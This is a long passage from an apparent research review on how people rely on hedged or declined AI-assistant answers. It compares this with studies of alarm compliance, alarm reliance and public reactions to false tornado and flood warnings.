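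In a second experiment, the explanations began with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers were more confident when the wording was more confident and when the explanation was longer, but longer explanations did not make them better at spotting errors. Their area under the curve (AUC) was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only a statement of confidence. An assistant that explains its doubts at length may therefore partly undo its own warning.

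Steyvers and colleagues then simulated an assistant that matches its wording to its confidence, by keeping only readers' ratings of answers whose wording matched the model's confidence. These ratings were better calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones more clearly, but the accuracy of readers' own final answers did not improve. Across the multiple-choice experiments, people who chose a different answer from the model's were right 33% of the time, while the answers they rejected were right 39% of the time. Readers may recognise a doubtful answer without knowing a better one.

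Readers' own judgement can lead them to accept wrong answers more often than right ones. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) used questions that most people had got wrong in a pilot study. People who saw only an assistant's answers accepted 78% of the wrong ones and 67% of the right ones. On questions like these, a hedge that only leads readers to rely on their own judgement could make their decisions worse.

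### Acceptance of right and wrong answers

*Examining the Impact of Large Language Models' Uncertainty Expression on User Reliance* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment on how people respond to hedged answers. The researchers asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers from an AI search tool, half of which were wrong. In two groups, half of the answers were hedged, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or impersonally ("It's unclear, but..."). The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge was no clue that an answer was wrong.

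Both kinds of hedge still lowered acceptance of wrong answers by a larger proportion than acceptance of right ones. First-person hedges cut acceptance of wrong answers from 56% to 48% and of right answers only from 92% to 89%. The probable explanation is that people could check. They could follow links or search the web, and in the first-person group they reported searching for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of plain ones. (The split between right and wrong answers was an exploratory analysis, so it needs confirmation.)

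People who saw first-person hedges also rejected more of the wrong answers that had no hedge, 44% compared with 33% in a group that never saw hedges. Their overall accuracy was higher too, at 73% compared with 64%, but people with no AI tool did about as well, at 74%. The group that saw first-person hedges was less willing to use the tool again, with an average rating of 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 in the group without hedges. Based on this study, Microsoft now recommends first-person hedges in its design guidance, though it warns that they can backfire and advises developers to test them with real users.

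In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) tested hedges where people had no way to look up the answer. They used a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI has to pick and place it. They showed 210 people recordings of the game and asked whether they would accept each move. Only 36% of the moves were right. When people saw the AI's original messages but not the board, they accepted 78% of wrong moves and 79% of right ones. When the messages also described the chosen piece precisely, people accepted only 57% of wrong moves, and the share of right moves they accepted hardly changed.

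The researchers then added hedges to these descriptions in two ways. For one group, they used the answer key to hedge about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. Acceptance of wrong moves fell to 36%, and acceptance of right moves fell to 74%. For another group, they hedged a move whenever the model's own uncertainty was high. That signal was poor, since 69% of the moves it flagged were wrong, compared with 64% of all moves. These hedges reduced acceptance of the flagged wrong moves from 57% to 41%, but reduced acceptance of the flagged right moves much more, from 87% to 49%.

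The result with the answer key shows that people respond to well-placed hedges. It can't show whether a hedge passes the test, because none of the correct moves had a hedge. A well-placed hedge is better than a plain answer, but if most of the hedged answers are wrong, declining may be better still.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared showing people uncertainty about a whole answer with showing them uncertainty about its parts. The 192 participants answered eight hard medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, which was wrong on half of them. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a bar with one uncertainty score for the whole answer, a diagram with scores for each step of the reasoning, or a darker background behind each word to which the model had assigned a lower probability. All participants could follow links and search the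 web.

The table applies the acceptance test to these three experiments. For Kim and colleagues' experiment, it compares plain and hedged answers within the same group. For the other two, it compares people who saw a hedge with people who didn't.

| Hedge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Value kept | Harm kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person words (Kim and colleagues) | 92% → 89% | 56% → 48% | 97% | 85% |
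| Impersonal words (Kim and colleagues) | 95% → 83% | 67% → 52% | 88% | 77% |
| Score for the whole answer (Villavicencio and colleagues) | 83% → 77% | 52% → 55% | 93% | 107% |
| Scores for reasoning steps (Villavicencio and colleagues) | 83% → 82% | 52% → 52% | 99% | 100% |
| Shading on single words (Villavicencio and colleagues) | 83% → 89% | 52% → 57% | 107% | 111% |
| Words placed by the model's own uncertainty (Poelitz and colleagues) | 87% → 49% | 57% → 41% | 56% | 72% |

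Only the hedges that Kim and colleagues tested pass. The other hedges' failure doesn't prove that they did harm, because the last row includes only 13 right moves, and Villavicencio and colleagues found no significant difference between conditions in how much people's acceptance of an answer depended on whether it was right. But neither experiment showed any sign that these hedges helped people tell good answers from bad.

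Readers probably need to be able to check an answer for a hedge to work, but that isn't enough. Villavicencio and colleagues' participants had links and a search panel, but the diagram made them use both less. They clicked links on 32% of questions instead of 56%, and searched on 25% instead of 34%. Some seem to have treated studying the diagram as a substitute for checking. The score for the whole answer didn't reduce checking, but people who saw it didn't reject more of the wrong answers either. The researchers suggest that the displayed scores were overconfident and that the questions were too hard, even for people who did check. One participant reported searching carefully and being highly confident, but got half of the questions right.

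Marking doubt on single words increased overall agreement with the model from 67% to 73%. This may be because most words in a fluent answer are highly probable, so the reader sees only one or two marked as doubtful. The three displays differed in design, in how the researchers obtained the scores, and in how much text each score covered, so a plain sentence of doubt about one claim might work better. For ibuprofen, an assistant could write "I'm sure about paracetamol, but check whether your other tablets contain naproxen", which also gives the reader something specific to check.

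### Words or numbers

A verbal hedge can mean different things to different readers. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reviews research in which people disagreed most about "possible", which some took to mean a chance near zero and others a chance near 50%. Small changes in wording can also affect whether people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 52% of answers that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% of those that began "I'm pretty confident it's". They relied on only 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's". A hedge that strong has almost the same effect as declining, because readers lose nearly all the value of a right answer.

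Numbers avoid some of this ambiguity. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites evidence that people prefer to hear numbers but prefer to use words themselves. It also warns that a number from a machine can imply more precision than the machine has, and that people with weak numeracy may misunderstand it.

A model may also overstate its certainty more often in numbers than in words. The model in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of uncertain cases when it answered in words and in 80% when it gave a number. Training can largely remove this difference. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), trained models were scored on how well the uncertainty they expressed matched their confidence, and they scored 0.76 to 0.78 with verbal hedges and 0.78 to 0.81 with numbers. Developers who train a model this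 way can choose whichever form readers handle better.

It remains unclear which form that is. The verbal hedges in the table pass the acceptance test when people can search the web, and the numerical score for the whole answer fails it. But the verbal hedges appeared on half of the answers and the score appeared on all of them, so the different results may not be due to the choice between words and numbers. An assistant could also give both, as in "probably yes, about 80%".

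### Hedging nearly every answer

If an assistant hedges nearly everything, readers can't use the hedges to decide which answers to check. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones without being asked to. Of the hedged answers, 64% were wrong, compared with 40% of the unhedged ones. These figures imply that about 44% of all the answers were wrong and that the hedges separated wrong answers from right ones with a d' of about 0.54.

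Suppose a developer makes the models hedge more readily without improving their ability to detect errors. The results below assume 1,000 answers, 444 of them wrong, and bell curves of equal width.

| Answers hedged | Errors that carry a hedge | Share of hedged answers that are wrong | Share of plain answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 171 | 110 | 64% | 40% |
| 488 | 269 | 55% | 34% |
| 825 | 399 | 48% | 26% |
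| 972 | 439 | 45% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 444 | 44% | No plain answers |

In the first row, a hedge should raise a reader's estimate that the answer is wrong from 44% to 64%. When 972 answers carry a hedge, it should raise the estimate by less than one percentage point, and when all of them do, it should not change the estimate at all. The remaining plain answers become more trustworthy, but there are few of them. A reader who checks every hedged answer finds about one error per 1.6 checks in the first row and one per 2.3 checks in the last.

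A hedge on every answer could still help people who overestimate the assistant or who would otherwise never check. The random hedges in Kim and colleagues' experiment were just as uninformative, yet they seem to have helped by prompting people to search. That benefit lasts only as long as people keep responding to the hedge.

The evidence that readers stop responding to frequent warnings is suggestive but not conclusive. In the salting experiment, the aid with the 10% threshold advised salt on 56 of 60 nights. People who saw only its advice lost $1,084 a night, the same as the control group with no aid, although following the advice would have cost them about $963. In an earlier version with a false alarm ratio of about 60%, people followed the advice for an average of three nights before abandoning it. But people advised to salt on only 15 nights were no more influenced by the aid, so frequent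 warnings are not the only reason people ignore advice. Adding the probability improved decisions even when the aid warned almost every night, because the number still varied from night to night.

The evidence on standard AI disclaimers is much weaker. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, surveyed 52 people and suggests that they overlook familiar warnings. When the text was about AI, they rated the influence of a disclaimer at the top as 3.11 out of 5. They rated it 3.12 when there was no disclaimer, so the question can't have measured the disclaimer's effect very well. Fields found little fatigue with tornado warnings, and the people who reported more of it trusted forecasters more. But each person in that experiment saw only three warnings, far fewer than the hedges a regular user of an assistant might see in a week.

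## How people who monitor alarms adjust to false alarms and misses

Psychologists have studied how people respond to frequent warnings from alarms for much longer than they have studied warnings from AI assistants. Pilots, plant operators and factory inspectors work with alarms that sometimes sound when nothing is wrong and sometimes fail to sound when something is. Experiments since the 1990s have measured how each kind of error changes what these people do next.

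### What each response should depend on

Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguished compliance from reliance. Suppose a light warns a pilot of ice in the carburettor, which can stop the engine. Compliance is acting when the light comes on, and reliance is leaving the engine alone, without checking for ice, while the light is off.

Meyer also worked out what a rational operator would do. As Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, summarize the argument, compliance should depend only on the share of alarms that are true, and reliance only on the share of silences that are safe. Once the light is on, the pilot needs to know how often there is ice when it is on. How often the light fails to come on has no bearing on that. (Researchers call the two shares the positive and negative predictive value. The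 first is 100% minus the false alarm ratio.)

Both shares change when a designer moves the cut-off. Suppose an operator checks a machine 1,000 times, the machine is faulty 200 of those times, and its alarm has a d' of 1.5. The two cut-offs below are those from the earlier example of the assistant with penalties of 1 and 4.

| Cut-off | True alarms | False alarms | Missed faults | Safe silences | Alarms that are true | Silences that are safe |
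|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 86 | 38 | 114 | 762 | 70% | 87% |
| Low | 155 | 181 | 45 | 619 | 46% | 93% |

With the low cut-off, the operator has less reason to comply with alarms and more reason to rely on silence. Whether this should change the operator's behaviour depends on how bad each kind of error is. If ignoring a fault is four times as bad as intervening for nothing, the operator should intervene whenever the chance of a fault is above 20%. At both cut-offs, that means acting on every alarm and trusting every silence, even though more than half the alarms are false at the lower one. So a fall in compliance after many false alarms is not always rational. An operator who can check the machine before acting could sensibly check more alarms as fewer of them turn out to be true.

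### An experiment with a hard-to-read gauge

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether each kind of error affects only the response it should. They had 32 students at the University of Illinois use a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while watching a gauge that the researchers had deliberately made hard to read. The students had to add a bar showing thousands to a needle showing hundreds, and press a key if the total was outside a range such as 5,500 ± 800.

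Each student did 80 trials of 30 seconds after some practice, and half the trials contained a failure. At the end of each trial, the screen flashed green or red to show whether the student had been right. One group had no help with the gauge. The other three heard a voice whenever an automated aid detected a failure:

- The perfect aid caught all 40 failures and gave no false alarms.
- The false-alarm-prone aid caught all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms.
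- The miss-prone aid caught 8 failures, missed 32 and gave no false alarms.

Students with a faulty aid knew beforehand which way it tended to err. With the false-alarm-prone aid, 56% of alarms were true and every silence was safe, so by Meyer's argument the students could ignore the gauge until an alarm sounded. With the miss-prone aid, every alarm was true but only 56% of silences were safe, so by the same argument they should have watched the gauge but acted on any alarm at once.

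| | No aid | Perfect | False-alarm-prone | Miss-prone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students' d' for failures | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Average response time to failures | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Response time after a true alarm | – | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| True alarms accepted | – | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| False alarms accepted | – | – | 35% | – |
| Safe silences accepted | – | 93% | 92% | 82% |
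| Missed failures that the student missed too | – | – | – | 5% |

The students with the miss-prone aid behaved much as Meyer's argument recommends. The misses reduced their reliance on the aid, and they watched the gauge closely enough to catch 95% of the failures it missed. Their compliance did not fall, and they responded to the aid's rare alarms as fast as students with the perfect aid did.

False alarms seemed to make students rely less on both the alarms and the silences. Students whose aid gave false alarms took about four times as long to respond to a true alarm as those with the perfect aid, probably because they checked the gauge first. They also did worse at the joystick task before any alarm had sounded, with an average tracking error of 243, compared with 98 and 131 in the two groups without a faulty aid. Dixon and colleagues conclude that these students kept looking at the gauge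 during silences, although silence always meant that nothing was wrong.

The paper also concludes that false alarms do more harm than misses, but the evidence for this comes only from the gauge. Tracking error was 243 with the false-alarm-prone aid and 182 with the miss-prone aid, a difference that was not statistically significant. On the gauge, students with the false-alarm-prone aid were slower and less accurate. They reported a failure on about 30% of the trials that had none, compared with 18% in the miss-prone group, mostly because they believed false alarms. Ignoring alarms does not explain their worse performance, since they caught 93% of failures, almost as many as the 96% in the miss-prone group.

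The worse tracking may not be a sign of distrust either. The false-alarm-prone aid sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, always within the first 12 seconds. Students could expect an alarm in almost every trial and knew it might be false, so it made sense to start reading the gauge early. Dixon and colleagues consider this explanation but point out that these students responded more slowly when the alarm came. The slower responses don't rule it out, since a student who had started early might still double-check a difficult gauge. The researchers also suggest that frequent alarms are distracting in themselves, and that false alarms are so noticeable that they lower trust in the whole aid.

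Both faulty aids were wrong in 40% of trials, which is an extreme rate, and each made only one type of error. The groups were also small. Each had eight students, but the researchers excluded one from the miss-prone group for very poor tracking. The finding that misses don't affect compliance is based on eight alarms for each of the remaining seven students in that group.

### Whether one kind of error affects both responses

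Wiczorek and colleagues repeated the test with aids that made both kinds of error. Sixty students looked at blurred grids of digits and decided whether each contained a 3. The aid first showed a red cue if it had found a 3 and a green cue if it had not. The researchers measured compliance and reliance by how far each cue moved a student's criterion from where it was without cues.

Students complied with red cues about equally whether 75% or 95% of the green ones were correct. But when only 75% of red cues were correct, instead of 95%, students stopped relying on the green ones, although 90% of green cues were correct in both cases. Dixon and colleagues found the same asymmetry. The visibility of false alarms can't easily explain it here, because both cues appeared on the screen and students learned after every decision whether they had been right. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people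 may fear missing something more than acting unnecessarily, so any doubt about an aid reduces reliance before compliance. With about 15 students in each group, though, the experiment could have failed to detect a modest effect of misses on compliance.

In a 2009 experiment, Rice had people search aerial photographs for weapons. False alarms mainly reduced compliance and misses mainly reduced reliance, but each also had a smaller effect on the other response.

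Chancey and Handley (2016), in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, found no direct crossover. False alarms affected only compliance, and misses affected only reliance. Their 88 participants flew a simulated aircraft while responding to a signalling system that was 90% or 60% reliable and prone to either false alarms or misses.

Chancey and Handley also tested whether errors changed people's behaviour by changing their trust. Trust helped explain how false alarms reduced compliance, but not how misses reduced reliance. Among people given higher stakes, false alarms also affected reliance indirectly, by changing their trust in how the system worked. Chancey (2016), in *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence*, argues that trust matters only when people face an obvious choice and see a risk in it. An alarm presents people with a choice, but they may not face an obvious one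 when the alarm is silent. A miss could therefore make someone watch a gauge more closely without changing how trustworthy they think the alarm is.

Other evidence suggests that accepting more false alarms can be better. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots do a steering task while an alarm warned them of aircraft on a collision course. For one group of 12, the alarm produced 10 false alarms and 10 misses per 80 aircraft. For another 12, the researchers lowered the alarm's cut-off, which produced 16 false alarms and 4 misses. The second group detected conflicts far better, with a d' of 3.38 compared with 1.89, and also steered more accurately.

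The two alarms were about equally sensitive, so Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain the improvement in detection. The second group sometimes responded more slowly, which gave the conflicts more time to become obvious. About 70% of this group's alarms were true, compared with 56% in Dixon and colleagues' experiment, and the researchers warn that the benefit might disappear if false alarms were much more common.

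Wickens and Colcombe also tried an alarm with a middle level for uncertain cases, which resembles a hedge. It brought no general benefit, and in the first experiment the pilots steered slightly worse with it. In the road-salting experiment, by contrast, adding a probability improved decisions. The pilots had to interpret the extra level while steering, whereas the people deciding whether to salt a road had no other task.

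Better estimates of the direct effects come from *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024), a meta-analysis of 22 studies in which people did two tasks at once with the help of an imperfect aid. People complied with alarms without checking about 7 percentage points more often for every 10-point rise in the percentage of alarms that were true, and relied on silence without checking about 9 points more often for every 10-point rise in the percentage of silences that were safe. The two effects did not differ statistically significantly, so the meta-analysis provides little evidence that people react more strongly to false alarms than to misses.

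The meta-analysis can't settle the crossover dispute, because it compares compliance only with the share of alarms that were true and reliance only with the share of silences that were safe. But Schuler also ran an experiment with 125 people and five versions of an aid, and gave participants feedback after every trial. The participants adjusted their responses to alarms and to silences separately, which supports Meyer's argument.

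In an experiment by Gérard and Manzey, which Schuler cites, people may have reacted to how many times more often the aid was wrong. Compliance fell by about 25% when the share of alarms that were false tripled, from 10% to 30%. Reliance fell by the same amount when the share of silences that hid a problem rose three and a half times, from 2% to 7%. The reaction to misses seems stronger if the changes are measured in percentage points, because the first share rose by 20 points and the second by only 5.

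### Alarm fatigue

In most safety-related workplaces, designers set alarm thresholds very low to miss as few dangerous events as possible. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) write in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* that most of the resulting alarms are false, and that operators may come to respond slowly or not at all. People often call this alarm fatigue, or the cry-wolf effect.

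Operators who ignore alarms may be making a reasonable decision about how to spend their time, although the word "fatigue" suggests that they are worn out. Wiczorek and Manzey, in *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, tested this with 56 people in a simulated chemical plant. Participants ordered chemicals while an alarm system checked containers of the finished product, and they had no way to check whether an alarm was correct. In every condition, the system caught 80% of faulty containers and gave false alarms for 40% of good ones. The researchers varied the share of faulty containers from 5% to 80%, which changed the share of alarms that were true from about 10% to 90%.

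When 70% or 90% of alarms were true, people responded to more than 90% of them. When fewer were true, people responded to about the share they believed to be true. Ratings of trust did not explain this pattern. Trust was lowest when half the alarms were true and somewhat higher when only 10% were, perhaps because people trusted an alarm more when they could predict whether it would be right.

If people ignore alarms because they have judged them correctly, telling them to pay more attention is unlikely to help much. Giving them an easy way to check alarms may help more. Schuler describes a series of experiments by Manzey and colleagues in which people ignored far fewer alarms once they could check them, even when checking took more effort. The participants began ignoring alarms again when the researchers gave them more work.

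People can also respond too much to a poor alarm. In Meyer's 2001 paper, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, students kept responding to uninformative warnings until the end of the experiment. Wiczorek and Meyer gave 80 students an aid that was either better or worse than they were at spotting faulty products. Feedback after each decision helped students use the good aid better, but did not stop them from using the bad one.

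Averages can hide large differences between people. Schuler and Yang, in *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, tested 41 students with an aid whose alarms were true 70% of the time. Over 100 trials, the average rate at which students accepted alarms without checking rose from 29% to 54%. But by the last 25 trials, roughly 15 students accepted nearly every alarm without checking, and about as many accepted almost none that way. If users of an assistant heed half its hedges on average, some may heed nearly all of them and others almost none.

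### Predictions for assistants

With an AI assistant, compliance means that the user heeds a hedge or a decline, for example by asking a pharmacist, and reliance means that the user accepts a plain answer without checking it. The alarm research predicts that users will react differently to an increase in needless hedges and declines than to an increase in wrong plain answers.

| Users see more... | Meyer's argument | Dixon and colleagues' result | Rice's result |
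|---|---|---|---|
| Needless hedges | They heed hedges less | They heed hedges less and check plain answers more | They heed hedges less and check plain answers slightly more |
| Wrong plain answers | They check plain answers more | They check plain answers more | They check plain answers more and heed hedges slightly less |

The strongest evidence is that false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance. Several experiments suggest that false alarms also reduce reliance, but others found no such effect. There is less evidence that misses reduce compliance.

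This disagreement affects where to set thresholds. If the machine alarm in the first table were an assistant that hedges, lowering its cut-off would raise the accuracy of its plain answers from 87% to 93%. If Meyer's argument is right, users would then check plain answers less. But if false alarms reduce users' trust in both hedges and plain answers, users might check plain answers more, because they would have seen 181 needless hedges instead of 38, and so waste time on answers that had become more reliable. In the formula for effects on later warnings, that wasted time would increase w, the future harm of a needless warning, and so favour a lower threshold for answering.

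These results could differ for AI assistants. In most of these experiments, people soon found out about every error, but a user who ignores a hedge or never checks it may not learn that it was needless. A wrong plain answer about painkillers, however, could have consequences that are hard to overlook. If the most visible errors damage trust the most, wrong plain answers could harm it more than needless hedges do.

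When an assistant fails to flag a wrong answer, it makes a false statement, whereas an alarm that misses a fault only stays silent. A user who notices the error may start to doubt everything the assistant writes, including its hedges, so misses could affect compliance more than they did in Dixon and colleagues' experiment. A needless hedge comes with a right answer, so a user who checks the answer learns that the assistant was more reliable than it suggested, which may make the hedge less annoying.

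Declines are the hardest to compare with alarms because a user who gets one can ask again, look elsewhere or stop using the assistant. The students in these experiments could do none of these. Each student also watched only one gauge or judged one kind of picture, whereas people ask assistants about many subjects, so a user might learn to ignore hedges about films but still ask a pharmacist when the assistant hedges about medicines.

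## How the public reacts to false alarms and missed warnings

In most alarm experiments, people get dozens of alarms and soon learn which were false. Residents of a town may get a few tornado or flood warnings a year, and often nobody tells them afterwards whether a warning was right. Emergency agencies still worry that false alarms teach the public to ignore warnings. According to PrepareCenter's *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023), agencies know false alarms can undermine their credibility, so they try to strike a balance between warning too much and too little. The right balance depends partly on whether false alarms really do lead people to ignore warnings.

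### The false alarm effect in the laboratory

In *Cry Wolf*, Breznitz (1984) reports a series of experiments in which volunteers expected an electric shock. In one version, three warnings led up to the shock, and the volunteers had three minutes to protect themselves. Most of those who did so acted as soon as the first warning began. Breznitz studied fear as well as protective behaviour, and found that when a threat did not materialise, people reacted less strongly to the next one, which the book calls the false alarm effect.

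These volunteers had little information except the warnings. A resident under a tornado warning can look at the sky, turn on the television or ring a neighbour, so a warning that has lost some credibility may still prompt a useful response. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, review earlier research outside the laboratory on hurricanes, floods and tornadoes. Most of these studies found that false alarms did not discourage people from responding later.

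Tornadoes in the United States ought to reveal the effect if it exists, because about three in four warnings are false alarms.

### Deaths and injuries

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared casualties from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false alarm ratios. They used regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12–29% higher and expected injuries 14–32% higher. The effect appeared whichever areas and periods they used to calculate the ratio. They also estimated that a fall in the national ratio over those years cut deaths by 4–11%.

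This is a rare attempt to measure w, the future harm of a needless warning, in lives. Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and the length of advance warning had about equally large effects on casualties, which suggested to them that the National Weather Service could not save lives by trading one kind of error for the other. The same would be true of any agency already at its best threshold. But the calculation counts only casualties. If it also counted the hours people spend sheltering for nothing, the best policy would be to warn somewhat less often.

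Casualty figures don't show whether anybody ignored a warning, so the link to behaviour is an inference. Areas with many false alarms may also be dangerous for other reasons. In the southeastern states, for example, weak and short-lived tornadoes are common, which adds to forecasters' worries about false alarms, and many people live in mobile homes, which offer little protection. Simmons and Sutter allowed for differences such as tornado frequency and intensity, but any local difference they left out or measured badly could be mistaken for an effect of false alarms.

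### What residents say they did

Between 2008 and 2010, Trainor and colleagues telephoned 804 households in counties that had just had a tornado or a tornado warning, and finished the interviews within a month of each event. People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have taken protective action. For every 10 percentage points added to the ratio, the odds of acting were about 18% lower, which would take somebody with a 60% chance of acting down to 55%. The odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing were about 39% lower for the same increase. Having no family emergency plan lowered the odds of acting by about 54%, as much as a difference of nearly 40 points in the false alarm ratio.

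The 804 interviews are weaker evidence than they appear, because they covered only 17 events. Everybody asked about the same event lived in the same county and so had the same false alarm ratio, which leaves at most 17 ratios to compare. The regression also did not adjust for storm strength, although some events were warnings with no tornado and others were tornadoes rated EF4, the second-highest rating. A few violent tornadoes in counties with low ratios could therefore account for much of the result. The response rate was only 11%, and Trainor and colleagues urge significant caution.

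Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found that neither a county's actual false alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted whether people said they had acted on a tornado alert. In 2016 they ran four online surveys of 4,162 adults in twelve southeastern states, and used postcodes to match people to their county's record over the previous five years.

The samples were large enough to make this null result informative. For a 10-point rise in the ratio, the published p-values imply a 95% confidence interval for the change in the odds of acting of about −3% to +15% in one pair of surveys and −6% to +13% in the other. Both intervals exclude the 18% fall found in the telephone survey, so the two studies conflict.

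The results may differ partly because Trainor and colleagues asked about an event in the past month, whereas Lim and colleagues asked about a past tornado that could have been years ago. The southeastern counties also had fairly similar false alarm ratios, averaging 87%, and about 30% of participants lived in a county where every warning had been false. If people lose patience as the ratio rises from, say, 40% to 70%, the effect could easily go undetected in a survey with so few people in that range.

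### Perceived false alarms and the official record

In both studies, people's impressions of how often false alarms occurred were largely unrelated to the official figures. Participants in two of the southeastern surveys rated the frequency in their area at 39 on average, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the correlation between their ratings and the actual false alarm ratio was only 0.01. In the telephone survey, 65% of people rated the frequency as 1 or 2 out of 10, although the ratio was above 50% in most areas.

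Respondents answered questions about how frequent false alarms were, not what share of warnings were false, so their answers don't show that people fail to notice false alarms. The southeastern counties had averaged about 12.6 warnings in five years, which works out at roughly two false alarms a year. Some of those would have been for another part of the county, and a resident could correctly call this infrequent.

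People also disagree about what a false alarm is. In the telephone survey, 41% of respondents defined it as a reasonable warning of something that then did not happen, such as a funnel cloud that never touched down. Another 35% described a warning given without good cause, and a few of them accused forecasters of lying. About 7% thought of a siren test or malfunction, and 2% said there was no such thing as a false alarm.

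The official definition counts a warning as a false alarm if the tornado came outside the warned area or period, or if the Weather Service could not confirm that there was one. A warning therefore counts as false if the tornado passes just outside the warned area, though people nearby may be very glad they sheltered. Conversely, residents can dismiss a correct warning as a false alarm because the tornado hit the other side of the county. Barnes and colleagues (2007) argued for rating warnings on a continuum that recognises near misses, instead of simply as right or wrong. If near misses do less damage to trust than baseless warnings, a false alarm ratio that counts them together will be a poor guide to how people behave.

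### Trust, and the direction of cause and effect

In *False Alarms and Missed Events*, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) matched a large survey with the Weather Service's records of warnings and tornadoes to study how warning errors affect people's responses. An earlier conference summary by Ripberger and colleagues describes an internet survey of 4,006 people in tornado-prone regions in September 2012. People's actual experience of false alarms and missed tornadoes partly explained how accurate they thought the warnings were. Those who thought the warnings were less accurate trusted the Weather Service less, and people with less trust were less likely to say they would take protective action in a hypothetical case.

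This is the most complete account of how a false alarm effect could work. But one survey can't show whether the distrust or the perceived false alarms came first. People who distrust the Weather Service for some other reason may remember more of its mistakes, and Trainor and colleagues warn that trust and perceived false alarms probably influence each other. Taking shelter is also harder than saying you would, so answers about a hypothetical tornado may not match what people do in a real one.

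The same difficulty affects research on floods. *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings* reports on 997 residents of Kyushu, in southern Japan. Once again, actual and perceived false alarm ratios were unrelated, this time regardless of how people defined a correct warning. People who perceived more false alarms were less likely to evacuate. Perhaps the false alarms discouraged them from leaving, but people who stayed at home might also have called the warnings unreliable to justify their choice.

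Lim and colleagues found the reverse. People who perceived 10 points more false alarms had about 8% higher odds of having acted on an alert. Those who rated alerts 10 points more accurate had 15–18% higher odds. The two ratings were almost unrelated, though they should be near opposites. Perhaps people who follow the weather closely notice more hits and more false alarms, or some people give high numbers to every question.

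| Study | Errors | Response | Result where errors were more common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | Actual false alarm ratio | Deaths and injuries | More casualties |
| Trainor and colleagues | Actual ratio | Reported action in the past month | Less action |
| Trainor and colleagues | Perceived frequency of false alarms | Reported action in the past month | No clear difference |
| Lim and colleagues | Actual ratio | Reported action in a past tornado | No clear difference |
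| Lim and colleagues | Perceived frequency of false alarms | Reported action in a past tornado | Slightly more action |
| Ripberger and colleagues | Perceived inaccuracy, including missed tornadoes | Intended action in a hypothetical case | Less trust and less action |
| *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings* | Perceived ratio | Evacuation | Less evacuation |

The rows on actual ratios deserve the most weight, because a county's record doesn't depend on a person's mood or memory. Two of the three point to a false alarm effect, but one of those measures casualties rather than behaviour, and the other covers only 17 events. A moderate effect therefore seems plausible but unproven. The studies give much less support to the stronger belief that people stop listening altogether. That fits the road-salting experiment, in which a modest cut in false alarms did little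 to improve compliance.

### Reactions to a single mistake

On 26 October 2024, Israel's earthquake warning system wrongly classified a planned military explosion as a magnitude 5.2 earthquake and sent the country's first public earthquake alert to more than a million people. Yagoda-Biran, Nof and Zwebner surveyed 1,043 people soon afterwards for *Monitoring public reaction to an unnecessary earthquake early warning alert* (2026). Because the alert had gone to only part of the country, they could compare people who received it with people who did not, which is closer to an experiment than comparing counties with different histories.

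After a year of almost daily missile alerts, the public remained largely willing to follow earthquake alerts, and most people still wanted warnings even of tremors that would do no damage. But people were less tolerant of false earthquake alerts than of false missile alerts. They may accept more false alarms when they know a danger is common, or when a missed warning seems worse. The survey measured attitudes after one mistake, so it doesn't show how people would respond to the next earthquake alert, or to one that came after ten mistakes.

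People may tolerate false alarms partly because a false alarm brings good news. Lim and colleagues asked people how they feel during a tornado warning and when no tornado comes. On a five-point scale, relief was 1.6 points higher after a false alarm, and gratitude was 1.4 points higher. Anger did not change, and embarrassment rose by only 0.1, though PrepareCenter notes that people who respond to a false alarm can feel foolish. In Kyushu, false alarms were associated with less anger and more pleasure, and perceived false alarms discouraged evacuation less among people who felt positive about them.

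Of the southeastern residents, 58% agreed that false alarms make them more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions. But 55% said false alarms make them more likely to look for more information before deciding what to do, and 38% said they second-guess later warnings. Looking for more information delays people in a tornado, but it may be the right response to a slower danger. Among people who had not acted on a past alert, "I did not believe the storm was a threat" was a more common reason than disbelief in the alert's accuracy, with 1,341 answers compared with 459.

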